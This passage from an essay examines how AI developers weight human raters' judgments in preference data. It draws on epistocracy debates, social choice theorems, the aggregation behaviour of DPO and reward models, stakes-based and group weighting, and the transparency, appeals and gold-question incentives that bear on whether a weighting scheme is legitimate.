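Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, turn this worry into a more general argument. They reconstruct the case for a competence test as follows, where voting "correctly" means choosing whichever option really is best:

1. Competence increases a person's chance of voting correctly.
2. So competent people are more likely to vote correctly than incompetent people.
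3. An electorate selected by a competence test contains a larger share of competent people.
4. So the average voter in that electorate is more likely to vote correctly than the average voter under universal suffrage.

Ingham and Wiens accept step 1 and do not dispute step 3. The mistake is inferring step 2 from step 1. Step 1 compares a person who has some knowledge with the same person without it, while step 2 compares two groups of people, who may differ in many other ways.

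Their analogy is with statins, drugs that reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins can have a higher risk than people who don't, because taking them is usually a sign that the person's risk was already high. If the drug cuts a typical patient's risk from 20% to 15%, and people who don't take it have a risk of 8%, the patients still have almost twice the risk of everyone else.

Competence could work in the same way. In this invented example, the knowledge on the test would raise anyone's chance of voting correctly by 10 percentage points:

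| Group | Share of citizens | Chance of voting correctly without the knowledge | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who acquire the knowledge | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| People who don't | 70% | 65% | 75% |

The people who acquire the knowledge vote correctly 60% of the time, and those who lack it do so 65% of the time. Universal suffrage gives an average of 63.5%. Restricting the vote to those who pass the test would lower the average to 60%, while teaching everyone would raise it to 70.5%.

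A gap like this could have several causes. Political knowledge takes effort to acquire and a single vote hardly ever changes an election, so the people who acquire it may often be partisans looking for arguments that support their side. A test of political knowledge would then select for partisanship, and partisans may read the evidence in a biased way. The gap could also arise without any failing in the people who pass. Suppose Party A is the better choice, and people with less access to university more often work in unionized jobs and support Party A out of loyalty to the labor movement. They would vote correctly more often than graduates, but for reasons unrelated to why Party A is better.

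Ingham and Wiens conclude from this that there is no reason to expect the average voter selected by a competence test to be more likely to vote correctly than the average voter under universal suffrage. They don't conclude that the selected voters would do worse, or that universal suffrage is better. But they think their conclusion is enough to rule out epistocracy as a practical proposal, because its supporters have offered no other serious reason for it.

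### Does the objection also count against democracy?

Brennan has several answers to the demographic objection. In his 2011 paper, he argues that if an exam excluded more people from disadvantaged groups, the injustice would lie in how society had treated those groups. He compares the exam to requiring surgeons to have medical degrees, which isn't unjust even though past oppression has kept some people out of medical school. In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018), he adds that the prediction of harm to disadvantaged groups relies on doubtful empirical assumptions. Ingham and Wiens explain that he means the assumption that people vote in their own interest, which he thinks they mostly don't. This answers only the version of the worry that depends on self-interest, since partisans and union members can also be wrong for unselfish reasons.

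Brennan (2020), in *The Demographic Objection to Democracy*, points out that advantaged people already have extra influence in democracies because they vote more often. He ranks eight systems by how much power they give to advantaged groups. Two forms of epistocracy do best. In one, everyone votes, and the government estimates statistically what the public would want if it were fully informed, correcting for demographic differences. In the other, citizens chosen by lottery earn the right to vote by completing training. Ordinary democracy ranks in the middle. Mill's scheme, plural voting, ranks seventh, and restricted suffrage ranks eighth. The system that most resembles weighting raters by reliability, plural voting, therefore does worse on this objection than giving everyone one vote.

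Ingham and Wiens doubt that the statistical version avoids the selection problem. It can correct for race or income, but among people of the same race and income, whatever leads some to know more about politics may also affect how they vote. The lottery avoids the problem if everyone drawn completes the training and then votes, as in the last column of the table. The problem returns if they have to pass an exam at the end, as in the version Brennan describes elsewhere.

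Mulligan thinks the demographic objection fails because it would also defeat democracy, and an objection that rules out every plausible form of government must be unsound. In *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, Gibbons (2025) accepts this reasoning and applies it to expanding the vote as well as restricting it. If we lived in an epistocracy and someone proposed giving everyone the vote, we would have no reason to expect the new voters to judge better, since they might have distorting traits of their own. The same doubt would have undercut Mill's argument that women's suffrage would lead to better results. It also applies to current proposals to give young people's votes more weight so that governments pay attention to the distant future.

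This is a fair point, and Ingham and Wiens had already said that their objection gives no reason to endorse universal suffrage. So a developer can't defend weighting raters equally just by pointing out that the case for unequal weights is weak. The claim that equal weights lead to better judgments also needs evidence. Gibbons thinks such evidence has to come from the particular setting, and cites independent central banks, which seem to control inflation better than those under political control.

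### What gold questions can settle

Developers can often get that evidence for annotation. Ingham and Wiens don't object to letting engineers choose between two bridge designs. Engineering knowledge may correlate with class or gender, but those traits probably don't affect which design an engineer picks. The objection applies only when competence correlates with another trait that makes people's decisions worse.

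With factual questions, a developer can test step 2 directly by scoring raters on one set of gold questions, giving more weight to the high scorers, and checking whether this improves the answers to a second set. The result already includes the effect of any distorting traits the high scorers have. Nobody can run this test on voters, because people disagree about which candidate was the right choice.

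Cooke's studies are tests of this kind, and most of them favor performance weights. The skeptical argument is therefore much weaker for questions such as whether a dosage is correct, and something like Brennan's principle applies. Nobody forces users to take a chatbot's advice, but a person who takes the wrong dose could fairly complain that the developer gave careless raters as much weight as careful ones.

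The gold questions have to resemble the questions on which the developer will use the weights. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if experts' scores depend on circumstances peculiar to the calibration questions, their results might not extend to the quantities analysts want to know. Subject matter can also make a difference. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), which applies Cooke's method to groups of language models, finds that a single reliability score for each model works well when the model's quality is fairly stable across subjects, and that the main benefit of Cooke's weights is that they can vary by subject.

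### From facts to values

The skeptical argument still applies when a developer uses raters' accuracy on facts to weight their judgments about contested values. Suppose 50 of 100 raters have university degrees and answer medical gold questions with 0.9 accuracy, while the other 50 answer with 0.75 accuracy. The log-odds rule gives each graduate a weight of 2.20 and each of the others 1.10. These weights are right for medical facts if the raters' errors are independent.

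Now the raters compare two replies to someone who asks about mixing recreational drugs. Both replies are accurate, but one is frank and the other mainly urges the person to stop. If 35 of the graduates and 10 of the others prefer the frank reply, it has 45% of the raters but 53% of the weight. Every rater was careful and the test measured medical knowledge correctly, but the weights have reversed the result on a question that the test didn't cover. Such a pattern is plausible, because more educated raters in PluriHarms tended to give lower harm ratings.

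If gold scores were unrelated to people's values, weighting by them would do little harm but be of no use, because it would leave the expected result unchanged and reduce the effective number of raters from 100 to 90. If the scores are related to people's values, the weights shift the result, but the gold questions provide no evidence that the shift is an improvement. There seems to be no study that tests whether people who are more accurate on gold questions also have better judgment on contested values. Such a study would need an agreed standard for better judgment, which people lack when they disagree about values.

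Carelessness is an exception. Someone who clicks at random on medical questions probably does so on contested ones too, and if a tenth of the raters do this, a 70–30 split looks like 68–32. A developer can use gold questions to identify some of these raters and remove them with a minimum score, much as Brennan would exclude incompetent voters. This doesn't justify giving a rater who scores 0.95 more say about values than one who scores 0.85.

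Values depend on facts, so a rater who knows how dangerous a particular drug combination is has a better basis for deciding how blunt the reply should be. This supports only step 1, that knowledge improves a given person's judgment. A developer can use it without favoring people who already have the knowledge. For example, the developer could give a random half of the raters a page of relevant facts and compare their choices with those of the other half. Because the halves are chosen at random, any systematic difference must come from the information. If the page changes people's choices, the developer can give it to everyone and keep the weights equal, which amounts to the lottery with training and no exam.

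Risk analysts can also weight experts by the interests or stakeholders they represent, an approach Cooke and Goossens call political consensus. In practice, each stakeholder group supplies the same number of experts, and all the experts get equal weight.

Scoring can also affect how honestly people answer. Clemen asked whether Cooke's method gives experts a reason to report what they believe, and the same question arises for raters. Raters whose weight depends on hidden gold questions do best to give the answer they think the developer wants whenever they suspect a test. On contested items, they can't be sure which questions are tests, so this could push them toward the developer's opinions.

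### Who has a claim to a say?

A citizen who loses a vote still has to obey the law, but a rater with a low weight usually isn't bound by the result in this way. Rating is a paid job, and the trained model has no special power over the people who did it. If the developer keeps its promises about pay and is honest about how it uses raters' work, a rater has only a weak complaint that another rater's judgments count for more. The complaint would be stronger from a rater whom the developer had recruited as a representative.

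The people who use the model, or are otherwise affected by its answers, can put the question to all the raters. Most of these people had no part in choosing the raters, and a high score on gold questions doesn't entitle a rater to decide for them how a chatbot should speak to someone in distress. In *Epistocracy and Public Interests*, Malcolm argues that universal suffrage has a practical advantage, because governments must consider the interests of everyone who can vote or risk losing power. Users have less protection than voters because they can't vote out the people whose judgments trained the chatbot, though they may be able to switch to another one. People harmed by someone else's use of the chatbot don't even have that option.

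Affected people may also know things that the raters don't. Méndez argues that a well-informed group drawn from similar backgrounds would probably lack access to what other people want from a policy. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* defends the related principle that people ought to take part in deliberations about their own interests, even if they aren't always the best judges of them. A developer could act on this by recruiting raters who have been through a mental health crisis to compare replies to people in one. But if it then weighted those raters by their scores on general medical questions, it would give more say to the ones with medical training, and could lose much of the knowledge it had recruited the others for.

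## What does treating raters as equals require?

A developer who can't justify giving competent raters more say over values could try to treat all raters as equals. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual judgments into collective decisions, has an exact condition for equal treatment, and most reliability weights violate it. But even raters with equal weights can differ greatly in how much say they have, and people disagree about what an equal say would be.

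### Anonymity and majority rule

Treating raters as equals requires what social choice theorists call anonymity, which means that the result stays the same when raters swap judgments. Only the number of judgments on each side can matter. Suppose one rater with a weight of 2.94 calls a reply safe, and three raters with weights of 0.36 each call it unsafe. "Safe" wins by 2.94 to 1.08. If the first rater swaps answers with one of the others, "unsafe" wins by 3.66 to 0.36. The result changes even though three of the four raters say "unsafe" both times, so the weights violate anonymity.

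In 1952, Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets them out, the procedure must:

- give a result for every possible set of votes;
- satisfy anonymity;
- treat the options alike, so that the result switches if everyone switches sides (neutrality);
- never turn against an option because it gained votes, and break a tie in favor of an option that gains one (positive responsiveness).

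Any other procedure gives up at least one of these, and reliability weights give up anonymity. Slightly unequal weights can be harmless in a vote. With weights of 4, 3 and 3, any two raters still outvote the third, so the result is the same as under majority rule. In training, even small differences matter because a reward model learns the weighted proportions, not just the winner.

Anonymity also limits what a developer can do by setting the weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that a developer who could choose new weights for every comparison could reproduce any model whose score gap on each comparison lies between the smallest and largest gaps among the raters. Where raters disagree, this includes models that favor either side. However, one fixed set of weights may serve people worse than weights tailored to each comparison,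 and the paper gives a formula for this loss.

### "The same rule applies to everyone"

A defender of reliability weights could reply that the rule doesn't single out any particular rater. "Weight each rater by past accuracy" applies to everyone, and two raters who swapped accuracy records would also swap weights.

Whether this satisfies anonymity depends on what people swap. The Dawid–Skene method would give the same results if Anna and Carla exchanged their complete answer sheets. But if they exchange answers to only one question and their weights stay the same, the result can change. The method gives the majority's answer a 63% probability when Anna disagrees with Ben and Carla, but 97% when Carla disagrees with Anna and Ben, even though the vote is two to one in both cases. May's condition concerns votes on one decision, and by that standard the method treats Anna and Carla differently.

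Swapping whole records is too weak a test of equal treatment. "Two votes for every landowner" would pass it, because the result would stay the same if people swapped their land along with their votes. Passing this test therefore shows only that the rule applies to everyone. The developer still has to explain why the property it rewards should give someone more say. Past accuracy is especially hard to justify for contested values, because a careful minority rater could improve their record only by giving answers they don't believe.

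### What DPO does with equal weights

Training a chatbot seldom involves an explicit vote, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the loss function as a "hidden ballot box". When all comparisons have equal weight, the hidden vote follows the Borda count, which scores an output by the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to an alternative drawn at random from the dataset.

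*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO, given enough pooled comparisons, ranks outputs by their average win rate against the alternatives. The paper builds on earlier work by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell. Training stops changing the score the model gives an output once the output's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the output with the higher actual win rate ends up with the higher score. The same holds for Bradley–Terry reward models, provided the model can give each output any score.

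The result therefore depends on which alternatives the raters saw. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half the raters are type A and half are type B.

| Output | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Output 2 narrowly beats output 1 when raters compare them, with 50.2% of the choices. But output 1 does better against output 3, winning 57.5% of the time compared with 52.0% for output 2. DPO ranks output 2 first if output 3 makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but ranks output 1 first if output 3 makes up 4%. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, every comparison has a weight of 1, and more data would not remove the difference.

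This can happen without anyone choosing the proportions. A language model may write many slightly different versions of the same answer, and each version adds another alternative to the dataset. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to outputs with many near-duplicates. These weights apply to outputs, so they don't rank people, but the developer has to decide when two outputs count as similar.

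The Borda count also tends to favor compromises. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. DPO chooses medium summaries, although long and short ones both have a higher average reward. Halpern and colleagues note that one can see such a choice as a consensus or as a preference for blandness.

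Real reward models are more restricted than the proof assumes, and some opinions may have no effect. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) shows that models that score an output by adding up its weighted features can't produce every ranking. If length is the only feature, for example, the model can rank three summaries from shortest to longest or the reverse, but it can't put the medium one first, however many raters prefer it. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that such training can even rank one output below another that every rater likes less.

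### Why anonymous data can't reveal the average

Shirali and colleagues would rather maximize the average reward, counting everyone equally. They say any other weighted average would need "strong justifications". But pooled comparisons without rater identities don't contain enough information to find that average.

Suppose output *a* wins 60% of its comparisons with output *b*. Every rater might prefer *a* by 0.41 points. Or three quarters of them might prefer *a* by 1.39 points, choosing it 80% of the time, while the other quarter prefer *b* by 10 points and practically never choose *a*. The average reward favors *a* by 0.41 points in the first case, but favors *b* by 1.46 points in the second. Collecting more anonymous comparisons would not distinguish the two cases, because both produce a 60% win rate.

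The developer therefore has to know which judgments came from the same person. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater can be enough to work out how common each type of preference is, under certain assumptions. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to correct DPO approximately. Their exact method uses only the items on which all types of rater agree, and they prove that no exact method of this kind can use the rest.

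The alternative is a separate reward model for each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* makes this more practical by treating each person's reward function as a mixture of a few shared ones, so a handful of numbers describes each rater. Deleting rater IDs makes this kind of equality impossible, even though it might look like a way of treating everyone alike.

### One person, one vote

Counting votes avoids measuring how much anyone cares. The Rae–Taylor theorem also provides a utilitarian argument for it. If each voter is equally likely to prefer either of two options, and everyone gains equally from getting their way, majority rule gives each voter the best chance of getting the outcome they prefer.

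With three or more outputs, giving each rater an equal vote may not determine a winner. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

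The Borda count gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A third method, ranked pairs, ignores the narrowest of these majorities, A's over B, and chooses B. All three methods satisfy anonymity. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result.

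A chatbot can also vary its answers. Halpern and colleagues discuss maximal lotteries, which pick outputs at random, using probabilities that no other mixture would beat in a majority comparison. In this example, the model would give answer B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. This avoids breaking the cycle arbitrarily, though users might object to getting different answers to the same question.

A permanent minority gains little from any of this. In the 80/20 example, the majority gets its way on nearly every contested item. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) attributes this to the training objective itself, which averages over groups and so systematically disadvantages minorities. A defender of majority rule could answer that losing a fair vote is not an injustice, but that is easier to accept for people who win some of the time.

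### Putting everyone on the same scale

A developer who lets strength of preference count has to compare one person's scores with another's. People who give extreme scores or choose firmly then gain influence, as Ruth did with her 100-point gap. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) recommends first putting everyone's scores on the same scale, which it compares to giving each voter one vote and an equal say.

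The best-known version is relative utilitarianism, which Dhillon and Mertens derived from axioms in 1999. It rescales each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adds the scores up. The economist Amartya Sen objected that other rescalings are just as symmetrical, such as setting everyone's worst option to 0 and making each person's scores add up to 1.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively favor giving all raters' scores the same variance. Suppose one rater likes half of all outputs and another likes only one in a hundred, and both score the outputs they like 1 and the rest 0. Rescaling each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1 changes nothing, because they already do, so the second rater rarely affects a choice. With equal variances, the second rater's preference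 for an output they like counts about five times as much as the first rater's, which makes up for how rarely it matters. Under some strong assumptions about what people know in advance, everyone is then equally likely to change the result.

The main difficulty with the 0-to-1 scale is that an output nobody would choose can change people's influence. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces this objection to Arrow. Suppose a rater gives *a* 60 points, *b* 50 and the worst output 40, so the gap between *a* and *b* is half the rater's range. Adding a terrible output that the rater scores 0 shrinks the gap to a sixth of the range. MacAskill and colleagues recommend normalizing over all the choices a person might face, partly because normalizing within each choice separately can lead to cycles. For raters, this would mean normalizing over all the outputs they have rated.

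Rescaling also removes real differences in how much people care. But one can keep those differences only if a rating point means the same thing for everyone. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) requires a common unit, meaning a good that always raises a person's utility by one when they get one more unit of it, whoever they are. It shows that no such good exists if people's preferences differ too much, and ratings of chatbot replies have no obvious common unit.

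Even equal variances don't guarantee that everyone benefits. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) gives an example in which one party can expect to lose from a compromise based on equal variances. A group of raters in that position would do better with a model trained only on its own judgments.

### Power in proportion to stakes

Equal weights may also be wrong because a decision affects some people much more than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, meaning how much it affects their interests, not how strongly they feel about it. They think this expresses equal respect better than equal votes do, since equal votes let people who are barely affected overrule those who are deeply affected. Like Estlund, they don't think competence entitles anyone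 to extra power.

They support the principle with a theorem. In a choice between two options, each person's vote has a weight equal to the difference the choice makes to their interests. If everyone votes in their own interest, the option with more weight behind it always has the higher total of interests. The results can't form a cycle, because they follow the order of the totals. The theorem also allows priority for people who are badly off, by counting a gain for more when the person has less.

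Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even someone who knew people's stakes precisely would still need a vote, because stakes show how much an option matters to people but not which option they prefer. A developer might know that wheelchair users have a lot at stake in how a chatbot describes accessible routes and still have to ask which description they want.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also support weighting votes by stakes, but they don't give extra priority to the worse-off. They respond to the worry that rich people would gain votes because they own more by arguing that a large sum of money need not be a strong interest, and that a few poor people about to lose a site important to their way of life could have more at stake than a billionaire investor.

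Angell and Huseby also reject Goodin and Tanasoca's proposal to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions. They think equal power is appropriate only when decisions affect people about equally. The proposal has some appeal for annotation, however, because if each rater had a fixed total weight to divide among their ratings, someone who called every output "much better" would gain nothing by it.

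The principle is hard to apply to raters because most of them judge replies meant for other people and so have no stake in them. A developer would have to give extra weight to raters who resemble the affected users. It would also have to estimate the stakes itself, because raters who reported their own could gain influence by exaggerating.

### Weights for groups

Weighting groups by their population shares gives each group the influence it would have if everyone took part. Conitzer and colleagues suggest starting with everyone an AI system will affect, and either drawing a representative sample or letting them elect representatives. The main difficulty is choosing the population and the traits to match. A chatbot's users can differ from the general public, and a sample that is representative by age and gender may still contain too few people with a particular religion or illness.

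The right weights also depend on how the method combines answers. Some methods reduce each group to a single vote, as Belay and colleagues did with their clusters. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, study which weights would give individuals equal influence in that case. A group four times as large should get twice the weight if people's preferences are independent, but closer to four times the weight if opinion divides along group lines.

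Another approach gives priority to whichever group the model serves worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trains a separate reward model for each group, then adjusts the language model to raise the lowest group's reward. It takes the idea from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which maximizes the welfare of the worst-off. This protects permanent minorities but ignores group size, so it can favor a small benefit to 5% of people over a large benefit to the other 95%.

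The method also has practical problems. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) finds that it serves a minority noticeably worse when that minority supplies less than about 20% of the data, probably because the minority's reward model has too little to learn from. The paper proposes letting the groups' reward models share what they learn. A deeper problem is that raters' choices reveal only the differences in reward between outputs. Adding 5 points to all of one group's rewards would leave its choices unchanged, but could change which group counts as worst served. Shirali and colleagues prove that only weighted averages therefore give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the data.

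### A jury chosen in the open

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets users of the system set the weights explicitly. Its model predicts how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. A user specifies a jury's makeup, such as six women and six men, and the system draws matching annotators and predicts their verdict. It repeats this with 100 juries and reports the median verdict.

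Moderators of online communities tried composing juries to judge toxic comments. Researchers analyzed the juries chosen by 16 of them, which had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors in the original dataset. Using these juries changed about 14% of classifications, mostly on comments that divided the annotators more than usual. The model also predicted the chosen jurors' labels better than a standard classifier did, with an average error of 0.62 compared with 1.05.

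Gordon and colleagues want organizations to publish their juries' composition, which makes the choice easier to criticize. But the method doesn't show which composition is fair, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could pick racist jurors, by accident or on purpose. Choosing jurors by demographics is also a rough way of choosing viewpoints. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) point out that demographic information added little to the predictions in Gordon and colleagues' tests.

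### One contested item, four standards

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot that their mother has just been diagnosed with dementia and asks what to expect. A frank reply describes the whole course of the illness. A gentle one offers reassurance and suggests seeing a doctor. A staged one gives a short outline and offers more detail. Of 100 raters, 30 have cared for a relative with dementia and 70 have not. The table shows how well each reply serves each group's interests, on a scale from 0 to 10. For now, we assume that a given score means the same for everyone.

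| Reply | Each of the 30 carers | Each of the 70 others |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 9 | 5 |
| Gentle | 2 | 7 |
| Staged | 6 | 6 |

Four of the standards give three different answers:

| Standard | Comparison | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 70 of 100 raters put gentle first | Gentle |
| Equal say, each person's scores rescaled from 0 to 1 | Totals: gentle 70, staged 52, frank 30 | Gentle |
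| Power in proportion to stakes | Totals: frank 620, staged 600, gentle 550 | Frank |
| Priority to the worst-served group | Lowest score: staged 6, frank 5, gentle 2 | Staged |

DPO on the pooled comparisons would also choose the gentle reply if the raters followed the Bradley–Terry model with these scores. Under the stakes standard, the frank reply wins because the choice matters more to carers. Giving priority to people who are badly served can change that result. For example, if we add up the logarithms of the scores, an extra point counts for more when someone's score is low, and the staged reply beats the frank one by 179.2 to 178.6. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem allows for such a priority, while Angell and Huseby would leave it out.

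The results also depend on whether the scale means the same thing for everyone. If the carers' scores should be halved, the vote and the rescaled totals don't change, but the gentle reply then wins under the stakes standard and the frank one wins under priority to the worst-served group.

Reweighting raters to match the public would favor the gentle reply if carers were 10% of the public, while reweighting them to match the people who ask such questions would favor the frank one if carers were 60% of that group. On a jury of twelve, seven carers could choose the frank reply but five could not, so whoever picks the jurors can decide the result before anyone reads the replies.

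## What would make a weighting scheme legitimate?

The carers and the other raters may never agree on the best reply to the dementia question, and choosing a standard doesn't settle the matter, because people disagree about the standards too. Someone still has to pick the weights. If the procedure for picking them is legitimate, the people who lose out can have reason to accept the choice, even if they would have chosen differently.

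### What people can demand of a procedure

Philosophers have developed their accounts of legitimacy mostly with governments in mind. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it could succeed only in secret. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that political power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably endorse. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) emphasizes the chance to contest decisions, since people who can't challenge a decision-maker are at its mercy.

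The closest precedent for a developer comes from private health insurers. In 1997, Norman Daniels and James Sabin asked how insurers could legitimately refuse to pay for treatments when patients reasonably disagree about priorities. They wanted insurers to publish their decisions and reasons, rely only on reasons that people seeking fair terms would accept as relevant, and let patients appeal. They also wanted someone to make sure that insurers follow these rules.

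Raters need to know how the developer scores them, because a low score can lose them pay or their next job. Users need to know whose judgments shaped the answers they get. People affected by someone else's use of the model, such as a patient whose doctor consults a chatbot, will probably never read the developer's documentation, so an auditor or regulator would have to check it on their behalf.

### A purpose and a reason

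A developer can start by writing down, for each kind of judgment, whether it wants raters to serve as assistants, witnesses or representatives, in Coyne's terms. It then needs to justify each factor that makes one rater count more than another.

| Ground for extra weight | Possible reason | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| High score on factual gold questions | These raters answer other factual questions more accurately | The weights don't improve answers to a second set of gold questions |
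| Consistent ratings | Less noise | The raters who lose weight repeat their own answers just as often |
| Membership of an underrepresented group | The data should match the public | Census figures show that the group already has its share |
| Many completed items | None; it follows from how the developer assigned the work | |

A developer can find a reason for any weights it likes, so the last column lists what would count against each reason. If the developer writes this down in advance, other people can check whether the reason holds. "We removed noise" would fail this check if the weights had mainly removed permissive raters.

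*CrowdWorkSheets* is more useful for documenting purposes than weights. Its 25 questions cover a dataset from task wording to release and maintenance, including the subjective aspects of the task and whether annotators can later withdraw their data. A developer could describe its weights under the question about how individual responses relate to the final labels. But no question is about how many judgments each person supplied or how much each person counted, so a developer could answer all 25 honestly without noticing that ten raters hold half the weight.

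### Publishing the distribution of influence

The missing entry could be as short as this one for the earlier dataset with ten prolific raters: "100 raters; effective number 36; the top tenth hold 50% of the weight." The developer could add the average weight of each demographic group, and of strict and permissive raters.

Privacy is the most serious objection to publishing average weights by group. *CrowdWorkSheets* warns that publishing annotators' personal characteristics can make them identifiable. If a pool contains only one rater over 70, the average weight for that age group is that person's weight. A developer can avoid this by reporting only on groups of, say, ten or more, and telling raters their own weights privately. This leaves out the smallest groups, which may lose the most from reweighting, so an auditor bound to confidentiality should see the full figures.

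Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection. A competitor could learn a lot from a formula that finds useful comparisons, but hardly anything from the fact that a tenth of the raters hold half the weight. Raters need to know more than that, though, because they can't contest a score without knowing what lowers it.

### Limiting one rater's share

Suppose the developer of the same dataset caps each rater at 2% of the total weight. Each prolific rater's weight then falls from 600 units to 150, which is 2% of the new total of 7,500. The effective number of raters rises from 36 to 90.

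The drawback is that each of the prolific raters' comparisons now counts for a quarter of what it did. If those raters are good at the task, the developer has paid for a lot of information that it barely uses. It can avoid most of this waste by limiting how many items it assigns to each person. That is harder with specialists, since there may be only three pharmacists in the pool. An exception for factual questions about medicines would be easy to justify, as long as the extra weight doesn't carry over to questions of tone.

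A cap on each individual's weight also doesn't limit the combined weight of people who act together. Fifty raters who follow the same instructions can hold half the total weight with 1% each.

### Appealing a low score

Crowdworkers seldom have much recourse. *CrowdWorkSheets* cites a survey in which 94% of workers had had work rejected or gone unpaid. Unclear instructions are often the cause, yet the people who wrote the instructions also judge the work, and some platforms let them keep the work they reject.

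The main objection to appeals is that reviewing them would take too much work, because careless raters could appeal too. But reviewers could often tell careful raters from careless ones by checking a few items. In the 80/20 example, the careful minority rater and the guesser both match the majority's answers 59% of the time, so each has about 41 mismatches per 100 items. Of these, 38 of the careful rater's are on contested items, while about 25 of the guesser's are plain errors on items that both groups answer alike. A reviewer who looked at ten mismatches from each would find, on average, fewer than one plain error by the careful rater and about six by the guesser. The reviewers would have to include people from both groups, or they might mistake disagreements on contested items for plain errors.

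Appeals can also expose gold questions, which raters could share with each other. The developer would have to retire and replace every question it discussed in an appeal.

### When agreement pays

Raters who know that agreement brings more money or more work have a reason to report what they expect others to say. Suppose a developer pays a bonus whenever a rater's answer matches that of another rater chosen at random. In the 80/20 example, a minority rater thinks a contested reply is unsafe but knows that 77% of raters will call it safe. Answering honestly earns the bonus 23% of the time, and answering "safe" earns it 77%. If the bonus instead depends on matching the majority vote of five raters, the chances are 8% and 92%.

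If every minority rater gives in, two randomly chosen raters agree on 90% of contested items instead of 65%, and the developer may think quality has improved. All the raters now score 95% and get equal weights, so a report on how influence is distributed would show perfect equality. But the data no longer contains the minority's view, so reweighting can't recover it.

A developer that rehires only the raters who agree creates the same pressure without bonuses. According to research that *CrowdWorkSheets* cites, annotators who find a task ambiguous tend to guess what the person who set it would say.

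Paying people regardless of their answers would remove the pressure but also reward guessing. Gold questions are a compromise. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study a contract that pays raters a base wage, plus a bonus if they pass a test on such questions. They assume that raters weigh the bonus against the effort of earning it.

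A rater who knows that the test is accurate can save effort by working only slightly above the pass mark. If the rater's effort were instead fixed comfortably above the mark, the chance of failing by bad luck would fall exponentially as the developer added gold questions. Liu and colleagues prove that, even under the best contract, a rater working as hard as the developer wants fails with a probability that shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 10 questions to 100 therefore cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 4.5. Some raters will still lose the bonus despite doing what the developer asked, which is another argument for appeals.

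The theory also implies that gold questions should have nearly certain answers and should look like all the other questions, so that raters can't recognize them and save their effort for them. To find such questions, Liu and colleagues use the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model matched the recorded preference on more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. Because a program selects the questions, replacing them after an appeal would take little work.

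They then hired 90 people on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants, to choose the safer of two chatbot responses. Each person judged nine pairs, two of which were gold questions, and earned a bonus of half the base pay for getting both gold questions right. The gold questions looked ordinary for 45 people but included an instruction to pick a particular response for the other 45. The table shows accuracy on the other seven pairs.

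| Type of gold question | People who passed | People who failed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful raters from careless ones somewhat better, though two questions per person is a very short test. The experiment can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was offered one. Liu and colleagues chose the other seven pairs for their clear answers, so the results don't extend to contested items.

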